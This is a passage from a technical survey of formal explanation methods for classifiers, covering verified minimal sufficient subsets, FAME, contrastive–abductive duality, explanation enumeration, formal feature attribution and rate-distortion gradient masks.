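Even with fewer queries, the verifier still has to analyze the whole network in each one. Bassan and colleagues reduce the network itself in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. Their method merges neurons that behave alike in the region under test, such as several whose outputs all stay close to 1. The smaller network outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest score for the predicted class is above the highest score for every other class, the subset is sufficient for the original network too.

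A small example in the paper has three features and two classes. With the last two features fixed, the original network scores the predicted class between 46 and 55 and the other class between 15 and 22. After merging, the ranges are 31 to 59 and 12 to 28. They are wider but still don't overlap, so the proof succeeds. With only the third feature fixed, the merged network gives 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, which proves nothing. Splitting off one of the merged neurons narrows the ranges to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, enough to show that the third feature is sufficient alone. (The example simplifies the merging step; the real method uses error bounds that are always valid.)

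The search starts with 10% of the neurons. When a proof fails, the search runs the apparent counterexample through the original network. If the decision changes there too, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise the failure may be due to the merging, so the search restores another 10% of the neurons and tries again. Most features can be decided on a fraction of the network.

The table gives the average time per explanation with and without merging, and the average size when both searches stop at a time limit. GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs. Its images and those of CIFAR-10 have 1,024 pixels each.

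| Dataset and radius | Time, full network | Time, merging | Time limit | Size, full network | Size, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB, 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

The time falls by 36% to 56%, but an explanation of one traffic sign still takes almost three hours. The gain in size comes from the time limit, because without it both searches would go through the features in the same order and find the same set.

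Bassan and colleagues also timed the method of Carter and colleagues on these images. On MNIST it took 323 seconds, longer than the verified search, and only 22% of its subsets had worst-case sufficiency within the radius. On the other two datasets it was faster than the verified search, at 554 and 95 seconds, but 0% and 6% of its subsets were sufficient in this sense. The times depend heavily on the implementation, since Carter, Jain and colleagues had reported 30 to 60 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

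VeriX took 8,815 seconds on a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. The merging method took 36 seconds on a network with the same architecture. These were separate experiments with different verifiers, so merging may account for only part of the difference.

Queiroz and colleagues simplify the network by dividing the domain instead. They split the range of a feature in half and check each half separately, and the subset is sufficient if it passes in both. In the MILP example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ range from 0 to 1, so the neuron's sum $2x_1 - x_2 - 1$ lies between −2 and 1 and the solver needs the switch. When $x_1 \le 0.5$, the sum is never positive, so the neuron always outputs zero and the solver can drop it. The switch remains in the other half, so the method runs two checks but simplifies only one. Queiroz and colleagues report savings of about 40%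 on some datasets with deeper networks. On small networks, the overhead of handling several slices often exceeded the savings.

Verifiers also tend to repeat work across queries. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store the combinations of switch settings that branch and bound has already ruled out. A combination that is impossible in one region is also impossible in any smaller region inside it, so later queries on those smaller regions can skip it.

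A deletion pass doesn't fully meet this condition, because each freed feature makes the region larger. But when a block search fails to free a whole block and then tries half of it, the new region lies inside the old one. Elsaleh and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 1.9 times across three kinds of task, including the search for minimal sufficient subsets.

### Why separate proofs don't add up

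All of these methods still decide on features in sequence. Testing the features in parallel and freeing every one that passes would be much faster, but the resulting subset might not be sufficient. Suppose the predicted class leads its only rival by 1.0, and two pixels can each reduce the lead by 0.6. Freeing either one alone leaves a lead of 0.4, so both pass, but freeing them together lets the rival win by 0.2.

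If freeing a feature allows a counterexample, freeing others as well won't remove it, so a search can keep all such features at once. Freeing several features at once, however, requires a proof that covers them all together.

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, gets such a proof from linear bounds on the network. For a rival class $i$, let $g_i(y)$ be its score minus the predicted class's score on an input $y$. The decision is safe while $g_i$ stays below zero for every rival. A technique called CROWN computes a linear function that is never below $g_i$ anywhere in the domain:

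$$g_i(y) \le a_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,(y_j - x_j).$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of the bound at the original input $x$, and $w_{ij}$ is its slope for pixel $j$. If a pixel can move by $\epsilon$ in either direction, it raises the bound by at most $c_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,\epsilon$. A batch $A$ can therefore be freed together if

$$a_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \le 0 \quad \text{for every rival class } i.$$

The bound is additive even though the network is not, so the worst-case effects of the pixels add up as they do in an additive model.

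### Choosing the batch

Each rival class has a budget of $-a_i$, and each freed pixel uses up part of every budget. Choosing the largest batch that stays within all of them is a knapsack problem. With a single rival, freeing the pixels that use the least of the budget first solves it, but with several rivals the problem is NP-hard. FAME therefore uses a greedy rule. It computes the largest share of any one budget that each pixel would use, and frees the pixels with the smallest such shares first.

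An example in the paper has two rival classes with budgets of 10 and 20:

| Pixel | Cost against a budget of 10 | Cost against a budget of 20 | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The rule frees pixel 3 and then pixel 1, which together use 5 and 11. Freeing pixel 2 as well would use 12, which exceeds the budget of 10, so the rule keeps it. This greedy rule loses little compared with an exact solver. In a single round on the four networks tested, it ended with at most nine more features on average and was 9 to 12 times as fast.

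The larger problem is that the bounds may be too loose. A linear function has to stay above the network everywhere in the domain, so it becomes less accurate as the domain grows. For the neuron with a sum between −2 and 1, the lowest straight line above the ReLU runs from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. When the sum is 0, the line gives 2/3 although the neuron outputs 0. If the inputs instead stay within 0.05 of $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the sum is always positive and the line is exact. These errors build up from layer to layer. In the worst case, $a_i$ is positive even at the original input, and FAME can't free any pixels.

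FAME avoids large domains by first considering only inputs in which at most $m$ pixels change. The bounds for this smaller domain are tighter, and they are valid for any batch of up to $m$ pixels because the domain includes every input that changes only those pixels. FAME tries different values of $m$ and frees the largest batch it finds. It then recomputes the bounds for a domain in which the freed pixels and at most $m$ others can change, and looks for another batch. When it finds no more batches, it tests the remaining pixels individually, still using CROWN.

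FAME recalculates the costs in each round, so it doesn't need an ordering of the features at the start. Boumazouza and colleagues see this as its main advantage, since ranking features by importance in advance requires much of the information that the explanation is supposed to provide.

### Minimal relative to the bounds

At the end of this process, CROWN can't certify the removal of any further pixel. Some remaining pixels may still be unnecessary, because CROWN's bounds can be too loose to prove that removing them is safe. Boumazouza and colleagues call the result an abstract minimal explanation. It is sufficient in the worst case for the original network, but minimal only with respect to these bounds.

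To obtain a subset-minimal set, FAME first runs adversarial attacks, which are fast searches for small changes that alter the decision. If an attack succeeds after one more pixel is freed, that pixel must stay in the set. VeriX+ then tests the undecided pixels with Marabou, a verifier that gives exact answers for ReLU networks.

The next table gives the average number of features kept and the average time per explanation. Of the 100 images per dataset, the averages include only those for which some change within the radius alters the decision. The radius was 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB, and all runs used an Apple M2 Pro with 16 GB of memory. "FC" means a fully connected network and "CNN" a convolutional one.

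| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, one round | FAME, repeated rounds | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280.16, 13.87 s | 448.37, 0.35 s | 225.14, 8.78 s | 224.41, 13.72 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 159.78, 56.72 s | 190.29, 0.51 s | 122.09, 5.60 s | 113.53, 33.75 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 313.42, 56.18 s | 243.18, 0.97 s | 332.74, 5.26 s | 332.66, 9.26 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338.28, 185.03 s | 379.34, 1.35 s | 322.42, 7.42 s | 322.42, 138.12 s |

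The strongest result is for GTSRB-CNN, where FAME finds sets of about 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+ takes 185 seconds and keeps 338. The VeriX+ sets are larger even though they are subset-minimal, because subset-minimal sets can differ in size. The exact phase that follows FAME removes no features on this network. It brings the total time to 138 seconds, almost all of it spent proving that the sets were already subset-minimal.

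The exact phase removes less than one feature on average on MNIST-FC and GTSRB-FC, and about nine on MNIST-CNN, so the bounds were good enough for these small networks. The paper gives a "distance to minimality" of 44 features for MNIST-FC and 104 for MNIST-CNN, but these figures match the number of features left for the exact phase to test, and most of those were necessary.

Boumazouza and colleagues say FAME consistently improves on VeriX+ in both size and time. The table supports this for three of the four networks. The exception is GTSRB-FC, where FAME is much faster but its sets contain about 333 features, compared with 313 for VeriX+. On MNIST-FC, the complete process takes practically as long as VeriX+ alone.

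For GTSRB-FC, one round leaves an average of 243 features but repeated rounds leave 333, and this increase is unexplained. Further rounds only free more features, so the average should not rise if both columns describe the same images and settings.

### The largest networks so far

The networks in the table are small. MNIST-FC has two hidden layers of 10 neurons, and the convolutional networks have four channels per layer. To test FAME on a deeper network, Boumazouza and colleagues used ResNet-2B, which has two residual blocks, five convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. Its developers trained it on CIFAR-10 to resist small disturbances, which tends to make verification easier. The radius was 2/255, or two steps on the usual brightness scale, and the experiment ran on an Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory.

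The exact VeriX+ pipeline ran out of time or memory on this network, while FAME finished on all 100 images. One round of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, because the initial bounds are loose in a deeper network. Repeated rounds freed 476 pixels and took about 32 minutes per image.

However, the appendix gives an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete process. It does not explain this drop, even though the last step can only free more pixels. Depending on which figure applies, the explanations kept either a little over half of the image or about three quarters. Without an exact check, we can't tell how many of the kept pixels are necessary.

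The CIFAR-10 network in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* has many more weights than ResNet-2B. It has two convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, one of which contains 4.2 million weights, compared with about 100,000 in the largest fully connected layer of ResNet-2B. But Bassan and colleagues used a radius of only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, because they found the network "not very robust". Depth, number of weights and radius all affect the difficulty, so neither experiment is larger in every respect. Both use images of 1,024 pixels, whereas Batched Gradient SIS handles ImageNet photographs of 89,401 pixels.

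### Timeouts and undecided queries

A verifier that relies on loose bounds is incomplete, so it sometimes returns neither a proof nor a counterexample. An exact verifier can also leave a query undecided if it runs out of time. In either case, the deletion pass must keep the feature fixed, because treating it as free would lose the guarantee, as replacing proofs with samples did for the additive models.

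With this rule, a timeout never makes an explanation insufficient, though the explanation may be larger than necessary. The pass has a proof for every feature it has freed, so it can stop at any point and return the features that are still fixed. On MNIST, the search on the full network still had 409 pixels fixed when it reached its 100-second limit, and it hadn't yet tested many of them.

An undecided query can leave the final set non-minimal. A feature with a real counterexample has to stay, and by monotonicity it still has to stay after the pass frees others. A feature kept because of a timeout may be unnecessary, so it is useful to report the two groups separately. If a final set of 300 features contains 250 with counterexamples, further deletion can't bring it below 250, though a different sufficient subset could have fewer than 250 features.

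The same caution applies to the minimality claim in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. The paper's proof assumes that once the method has restored the full network, each query ends in either a proof or a real counterexample. But the method computes ranges that contain the network's outputs, not exact outputs, so a query can remain undecided even on the full network. The subset is then still sufficient, but it may not be subset-minimal.

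A timeout affects the hitting-set algorithm more than it affects deletion. The algorithm's candidates are all insufficient until the last one, so a run that stops early returns no explanation. The size of the latest candidate is still a lower bound on the size of a minimum sufficient subset, and it can be compared with the size of the subset that a deletion pass returns. An undecided query can also block the algorithm, which needs a proof of sufficiency to stop or a counterexample to choose a new candidate.

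## Several valid answers for one prediction

A deletion pass and the hitting-set algorithm for a minimum subset each return one sufficient subset, but the same prediction may have many others that are just as small.

A committee of three approves a proposal if at least two members vote for it. Each vote is a feature, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and all three votes are 1. Any two of these votes guarantee approval regardless of the third, but one vote alone does not, so {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are all minimum subsets. This holds under both the worst-case standard and masked sufficiency with a baseline of 0.

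The number of answers grows quickly with the number of features. If any 10 of 20 votes are enough, there are

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

minimal subsets. No model with 20 features can have more. Subset-minimal sets never contain one another, and Sperner's theorem, a classical result about families of sets, gives this number as the maximum for such a family.

### What a disjoint collection leaves out

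The SIScollection procedure masks each subset it finds before it looks for the next. In the 10-of-20 vote, it finds ten votes, masks them, finds the other ten and stops, so it reports 2 of the 184,756 minimal subsets. For the committee of three, it reports only one subset, because the one remaining vote is not enough.

Carter and colleagues accepted this limit to keep the search and the collection manageable. If overlaps were allowed, most of the additional answers would be near-copies. There are 100 ways to swap one vote in a ten-vote subset for one outside it, and each swap gives another valid answer. Disjoint subsets are also easy to read as separate pieces of evidence. One beer review in the paper has three such subsets, each enough for a high aroma rating.

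Each listed subset reaches the threshold on its own, and the features outside the collection do not reach it even when combined. If, for this model, unmasking more features never makes a sufficient subset insufficient, then every sufficient subset shares at least one feature with the collection.

Features outside the collection can still matter. If the collection for the committee is {1, 2}, vote 3 is missing even though it has exactly the same role as the other two. Carter and colleagues' claim that the values responsible for the decision necessarily lie within the collection is too strong for this example. A prediction can also have several valid explanations when its collection has only one subset. If all the sufficient subsets share a feature, the collection can contain only one of them, however many there are.

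### The removal order picks the answer

A deletion pass that checks the committee's votes in the order 1, 2, 3 frees vote 1, has to keep votes 2 and 3, and returns {2, 3}. In the reverse order, it returns {1, 2}.

Under worst-case sufficiency, the pass can return any subset-minimal set, depending on the order in which it tries the features. To get a particular set, we put all the features outside it first. The pass frees them all because the set is sufficient without them. It then keeps every feature in the set because the set is minimal. The order therefore determines which answer we get, even if it is just the order in which a program stores the features.

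Ignatiev and colleagues saw this effect in their networks for telling two handwritten digits apart. Their pass started at the top-left corner and ended at the bottom right. For both a 1 and a 3, it removed the top part of the image and kept the bottom. They note that this explanation is logically correct but gives no reasonable hint about why the network chose that digit. They then tried removing the pixels far from the centre first, and also removing dark pixels before light ones, which gave different explanations of the same predictions.

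None of the explanations for the 1 followed the shape of the digit. A 3 can cover much of the same area, so the explanation also needs pixels that rule out a 3. The location of the remaining pixels is weak evidence about which part of the image the network relies on. An explanation may be at the bottom or in the centre because the pass reached that area last. FAME does not need a pixel order at the start, but its greedy rule for choosing which pixels to free also produces just one of many valid answers.

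Different explanations of one input can also come from different models. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four networks separately to predict a US Congress member's party from 16 votes. For one Republican's record, the explanations of the networks' predictions contained three to five votes each. The networks may compute different functions, so this variation doesn't show that any one network's prediction has several explanations.

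### Contrastive explanations and duality

A contrastive explanation is a subset-minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision. It answers the question "why not a different decision?" In the committee, changing one vote leaves two in favour, so defeating the proposal takes two changes. The contrastive explanations are therefore {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the same sets as the abductive explanations.

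This is a coincidence of the example. In the 10-of-20 vote, 11 votes must change before fewer than 10 remain, so there are 167,960 contrastive explanations with 11 votes each.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. The hitting-set algorithm already relied on the fact that a sufficient subset contains a feature from every contrastive explanation. Conversely, if a set $S$ is not sufficient, some counterexample changes only features outside $S$, and those features include a contrastive explanation that $S$ misses. So $S$ is sufficient exactly when it contains a feature from every contrastive explanation. The same argument with the roles exchanged proves the reverse.

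The paper's running example is a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts "skip" for anything long and "read" for anything short that starts a new thread. For a short follow-up, it predicts "read" if the user knows the author and "skip" otherwise. The input is a short item that starts a new thread. The user knows its author and sees it at work.

Changing the length alone changes the prediction. If the length stays the same, both the thread and the author have to change. The contrastive explanations are therefore {length} and {thread, author}, and their minimal hitting sets are {length, thread} and {length, author}. The paper gives {length, thread} as the only abductive explanation, but {length, author} is also sufficient because the tree predicts "read" for every short item by a known author. Valid explanations are evidently easy to overlook, even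 in a small tree with four features.

The duality makes it possible to learn about all the abductive explanations without listing them. A feature that is a contrastive explanation by itself, such as length, belongs to every abductive explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature is in some abductive explanation exactly when it is in some contrastive one. The place where the user sees the item, for example, is in no explanation of either kind.

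These results depend on worst-case sufficiency. In the a-b-c example, {a} has masked sufficiency, but masking b alone lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.5, and the decision no longer holds. The duality fails because {a} doesn't include b. The duality also applies only when the prediction may change to any other class, not when it must change to a particular one.

### Listing every explanation

Contrastive explanations are often easier to find than abductive ones. Ignatiev and colleagues note that finding one contrastive explanation takes a number of solver calls that grows only logarithmically, whereas the known methods for finding one abductive explanation need a linear number in the worst case. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) similarly notes that computing contrastive examples and then their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching directly for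 a minimum subset.

For decision trees, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to compute all the contrastive explanations in polynomial time. Each path to a different class gives a set of features that would have to change for the input to follow it. The contrastive explanations are the sets that don't contain any of the others, so there are at most as many of them as there are paths. A few contrastive explanations can still produce many abductive ones. For example, if the contrastive explanations are ten pairs with no features in common, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ abductive explanations, because each abductive explanation takes one feature from every pair.

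To list both kinds, the enumeration algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues continues where the hitting-set algorithm for one minimum subset would stop. Each new candidate has to hit every contrastive explanation found so far and must not contain an abductive explanation already found. If the candidate is insufficient, the algorithm shrinks the counterexample to a contrastive explanation and records it. On the committee, a run could look like this:

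| Candidate | Sufficient? | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
| empty subset | no | contrastive {1, 2} |
| {1} | no | contrastive {2, 3} |
| {2} | no | contrastive {1, 3} |
| {1, 2} | yes | abductive {1, 2} |
| {1, 3} | yes | abductive {1, 3} |
| {2, 3} | yes | abductive {2, 3} |

No candidate remains after the last row, so the list is complete. Each sufficient candidate is also subset-minimal, because it is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far. Dropping any feature would leave one of those explanations unhit, so the remaining features would not be sufficient.

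Ignatiev and colleagues ran the algorithm on models that combine 50 small decision trees per class. They listed every explanation for every input in six datasets. For the spam dataset, they kept only ten words per email to make the computation feasible.

| Dataset | Abductive explanations per input | Contrastive explanations per input | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 s |
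| compas | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 s |
| spam | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.9 s |
| adult | 9.4 | 11.9 | 1.4 s |
| recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 s |
| german | 59.2 | 66.8 | 16.9 s |

All these figures are averages. A German credit decision typically has about 59 valid explanations, so a method that returns a single subset omits nearly all of them. On the lending data, a single subset often leaves out few alternatives. The times are short because the models are small and the tables have few columns. A single deletion pass on the tiny MNIST networks took almost a minute, and a complete list would take many such searches.

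An incomplete list of contrastive explanations can still be useful. In another experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained a tree model to tell real MNIST digits from fakes made by an image generator. For one real 6, many pixels near the edge of the image were each a contrastive explanation by themselves, so they belonged to every abductive explanation. The generator tends to leave a few grey pixels at the edges, which rarely happens in real digits, and the classifier had learned to use this difference.

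### Counting explanations of photographs

For photographs, researchers count the explanations that a limited search can find. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each ImageNet photograph into a grid of 49 patches and called a set of patches sufficient if it kept the network's confidence in its original class above 90% of the confidence for the whole image. Their beam search starts with the patches that an attention map rates highest and adds one patch at a time to each candidate set. The widest version keeps the 15 best sets at each step. For about 80% of the 50,000 images, the search found a sufficient set of at most ten patches, or about a fifth of the image.

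The paper reports an average of 1.87 disjoint sufficient sets per image, meaning sets with no patch in common, and 4.51 if two sets may share one patch. But its breakdown by image shows only one disjoint set for 79% of the images and two for 15%, which implies an average of about 1.2. The paper also gives two as the most common number, which contradicts the 79%. The results show that some images have several disjoint sufficient sets, but not how common this is. The search can also miss sufficient sets, and the limit on overlap excludes most sets that are nearly identical to each other.

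In an example from Chockler, Kelly and Kroening's *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023), a network labels a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the explanations for this label contain part of the racket and have a confidence of about 0.23. A third contains only part of the player's shorts and has a confidence of 0.25. Someone who saw only one of the first two would have no reason to suspect a problem.

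Their tool, MULTEX, ranks pixels by their approximate causal responsibility. A feature's responsibility is $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of features in the smallest cause of the decision that includes it. In the committee, each vote has responsibility 1/2, because one other vote must also change to defeat the proposal. MULTEX then builds several explanations from the ranking, and the user can choose how much they may overlap. Chockler and colleagues prove that checking whether a candidate is a further explanation is no easier when one explanation is already known. The problem remains complete for DP, a complexity class that contains both NP and coNP.

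Chockler and colleagues report that MULTEX consistently found more explanations than the method of Shitole and colleagues on three models and three datasets. However, the two methods use different standards. MULTEX requires the original label to remain the network's top choice, while Shitole and colleagues use a confidence threshold. For confident predictions, the threshold is stricter, although Chockler and colleagues describe their own requirement as far stricter. If the network is 95% confident in the label given the whole image, Shitole and colleagues require a confidence above 85.5%, which always makes the label the top choice. In the racket example, a confidence of about 23% was enough to make the label the top choice.

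### Showing several explanations to people

Shitole and colleagues display their results as a structured attention graph. The graph has three sufficient sets of patches at the top, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows what remains after removing each patch in turn, and the network's confidence. The removals continue until the confidence falls below 40%.

Sixty engineering students, in three groups, took part in a test of the graph. Each student saw ten photographs, each with two partly covered versions, and predicted which version the network would more confidently assign to the original class. Students with the graph got 8.6 answers right on average. Students with heatmaps from two established methods, I-GOS and Grad-CAM, averaged 5.4 and 5.3, little better than the 5 expected from guessing. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021),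 a later account of this work, suggests that a heatmap may mislead people by directing their attention to a single explanation.

Another 40 students used simplified versions. Those who saw only the sufficient sets, without the graph below them, scored significantly lower than those who saw the full version, so the list of explanations was more useful when it also showed the effect of removing each patch. However, the task favoured the graph because it asked about the network's confidence in partly covered images, which is the kind of information the graph shows. Students also took longer to interpret the graph than a heatmap.

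### Reporting one answer or stating a preference

When a prediction has several valid explanations, the simplest response is to report one of them, as a deletion pass or a gradient mask does by default. This is enough for a user who only needs a guarantee that the other features can't change the decision, but it's a poor basis for judging which features the model uses. A lender, for example, could choose a deletion order that keeps an embarrassing feature out of the explanation unless every valid explanation includes it.

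A stated preference makes the choice less arbitrary. One option is to prefer the smallest subset, but that doesn't narrow down the 184,756 answers to the 10-of-20 vote, which are all the same size. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest giving features different weights. If the committee's votes have weights 1, 2 and 3, {1, 2} is the explanation with the lowest total weight, 3. The reader then knows why this answer was chosen, but the reason comes from the user, not the model. If we prefer central pixels because the subject of a photograph is usually in the centre, the explanation will tend to look sensible even for a network that could decide equally well from the background.

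### Learning to propose many explanations

Listing all the explanations avoids this choice, but a complete list may take too much computation. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* trains a program to propose many different minimal subsets, using only whether each proposed subset passes a test. The program learns by reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour to get higher rewards. If it is rewarded for every sufficient subset, it can propose large ones. Adding a penalty for size leads it to propose the smallest subset repeatedly.

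The method therefore rewards each proposal for what it adds to the others in the same batch. If sufficiency is monotone, every subset that contains a sufficient subset is also sufficient. The reward for a sufficient proposal is the total weight of the subsets that contain it and no other sufficient proposal in the batch. Suppose a batch for the committee contains {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, all of which are sufficient. The full set earns nothing because it contains the other two. The pair {1, 2} earns only its own weight, because the full set also contains {1, 3}. By default, the weight of a subset is the probability of drawing it when each feature is included with probability 0.7, so the pair earns $0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.147$.

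In a controlled test on logical formulas with known answers, the paper's method found 67% of the minimal sufficient subsets, compared with 24% for the best competing methods and 7% for a standard method with a size penalty. About three quarters of the sufficient subsets it proposed were minimal. The formulas had 14 variables and an average of 18.1 minimal sufficient subsets each. Trying all 16,384 possible subsets of the variables would have found every answer with fewer tests than the 57,600 per formula that two of the competing methods used in training.

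A more demanding experiment searched for small circuits in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The features were 476 components of the network, and a circuit was sufficient if replacing the activations of all the other components changed the model's output only slightly. For three subjects from an exam benchmark, the method found 14, 10 and 8 different circuits. The 14 circuits for one subject together used 189 components, but only 7 appeared in all 14. Any one of these circuits would therefore have left out many of the components that can support the behaviour. Because sufficiency is not always monotone here, the paper checked only that the circuits were one-step minimal, and it may have missed others.

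### A score for each feature

A long list of explanations is hard to read, so some researchers summarize it. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey propose formal feature attribution (FFA) in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023). A feature's score is the share of abductive explanations that contain it. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all abductive explanations, then

$$\mathrm{ffa}(i) = \frac{|\{X \in \mathcal{A} : i \in X\}|}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

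A weighted version counts each explanation as $1/|X|$ instead of 1, so a short explanation adds more to a feature's score than a long one. In the committee example, each vote scores 2/3, or 1/3 with weights. In the example of the user who reads or skips an item, length scores 1, and thread and author score 1/2 each.

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) notes that these scores correspond exactly to the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices, which measure the power of members in a voting body. The scores don't depend on traversal order, and a feature that belongs to no explanation scores zero. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) applies FFA to automata, simple machines that read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it. The paper calls FFA an unbiased measure of each feature's influence.

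However, the scores don't show which features belong together. Suppose a model with four features outputs "yes" if features 1 and 2 are both 1 or features 3 and 4 are both 1. A second model outputs "yes" if at least two of the four are 1. For an input of all ones, the first model has two explanations and the second has six. Every feature scores 1/2 in both models, or 1/4 with weights, even though features 1 and 3 together are sufficient only in the second.

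The scores also depend on how the data represent each fact. Suppose a model says "yes" if a and b are both 1 or if c is 1. The explanations are {a, b} and {c}, so each feature scores 1/2. Now replace b with nine features, any one of which can take its place. Nine explanations now contain a and one contains only c, so a scores 0.9 and c scores 0.1. The feature c is still enough by itself, but its score falls because there are more alternatives to it. "Unbiased" is therefore accurate only in the sense that every explanation counts equally.

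A summary also loses the small size that makes a sufficient subset attractive. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) points out that the features with non-zero scores usually form a much larger set than a single abductive explanation. In the 10-of-20 vote, for example, all 20 features have a score of 1/2.

Exact scores require the complete list of explanations. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) describes an enumeration algorithm that can stop early and estimate the scores from the explanations found so far. The algorithm repeatedly picks a set of features and tests whether changing them can affect the decision. If not, the remaining features are sufficient, and the algorithm shrinks them to an abductive explanation. On the committee, it begins by changing nothing, so it finds an abductive explanation immediately, whereas the run in the table above first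 found three contrastive ones. If it stopped after finding {1, 2}, it would give votes 1 and 2 a score of 1 and vote 3 a score of 0, although all three have an exact score of 2/3.

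## Gradient masks as a continuous version of the problem

An attribution score such as FFA summarizes subsets that a discrete search has already found. A gradient mask also gives every feature a number, but getting a subset from these weights requires a cut-off.

### From a choice to a weight

Let $m_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. The size of the subset is then $\sum_i m_i$, and the masked input has the entries

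$$u_i = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i) z_i.$$

This only rewrites the discrete problem. The relaxation lets each weight take any value from 0 to 1, and it replaces the requirement to reach the threshold with a penalty for falling short:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^p} \; \lambda \sum_i m_i + \max(0,\; \tau - f(u)).$$

A simpler objective, in the line of Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, has no threshold and rewards a high score directly:

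$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^p} \; \lambda \sum_i m_i - f(u).$$

$\lambda$ is the penalty for each feature kept. In the admissions example, with weights restricted to 0 and 1, the best mask at $\lambda = 0.1$ keeps work experience and good grades. At $\lambda = 0.05$, it also keeps first-time status, which raises the score by 0.0833. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the best mask is empty, because keeping the pair adds a penalty of 1.0 and raises the score by only 0.9055. The user can't tell in advance which $\lambda$ gives a mask that reaches the threshold, and may have to try several.

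As in Batched Gradient SIS, one backward pass gives the derivative of the score with respect to every weight. Under the second objective, a descent step raises a weight if this derivative is greater than $\lambda$ and lowers it otherwise.

### The rate-distortion framework

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) states the discrete problem, then relaxes it into a continuous one. The term "rate-distortion" comes from the theory of lossy compression, where the rate is the length of the compressed description and the distortion is the error after reconstruction. Here the description is the set of kept features, and the distortion measures how much the score changes when the other features are randomized.

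For a subset $S$, let $y$ agree with $x$ on $S$ and take random values elsewhere. The distortion is

$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,(f(x) - f(y))^2\right],$$

and the rate-distortion function gives the size of the smallest subset with a distortion of at most $\epsilon$:

$$R(\epsilon) = \min\{\, |S| : D(S) \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

If the classifier outputs only 0 or 1, the framework is the same as probabilistic sufficiency. The squared difference is 1 when the decision changes and 0 when it doesn't, so the distortion is half the probability of a change. A subset therefore keeps the decision with probability at least 0.95 exactly when its distortion is at most 0.025.

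For a graded score, the subset with lower distortion can be the one that loses the decision. Suppose the input scores 0.75 and the threshold is 0.7. A subset that always scores 0.99 keeps the decision but has a distortion of 0.029. Another that always scores 0.60 loses the decision but has a distortion of only 0.011. Distortion measures how far the score moves in either direction, even when the decision stays the same.

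The random values also don't depend on the kept features, unlike those in the method of Wang and colleagues. If two columns of a table always match in the data, fixing one can still leave the other with a random value that doesn't match it.

To relax the problem, Macdonald and colleagues replace the subset with a vector of weights $s$ and mix the input with random noise $n$:

$$y_i = s_i x_i + (1 - s_i)\, n_i.$$

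They then minimize $D(s) + \lambda \sum_i s_i$ by gradient descent, clipping each weight to the range from 0 to 1. If every weight is 0 or 1, $D(s)$ equals the discrete distortion.

The distortion is an average over random inputs, which is hard to compute exactly. It splits into two parts,

$$D(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(y)])^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[f(y)],$$

so the method needs only the mean and variance of the score. Instead of sampling, it tracks these two quantities through the network one layer at a time, treating the values in each layer as normally distributed. The mean of a ReLU neuron's output then has a closed formula. If the neuron's sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is about 0.40, whereas passing only the mean through the neuron would give 0.

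The simpler of two versions ignores correlations between neurons. If a neuron subtracts two inputs that are always equal, its true variance is zero, but this version adds their variances. The other tracks the main correlations with a low-rank approximation, which takes more computation. In both versions, the optimizer works on an estimate of the distortion, so the weights it finds may work less well on the real network.

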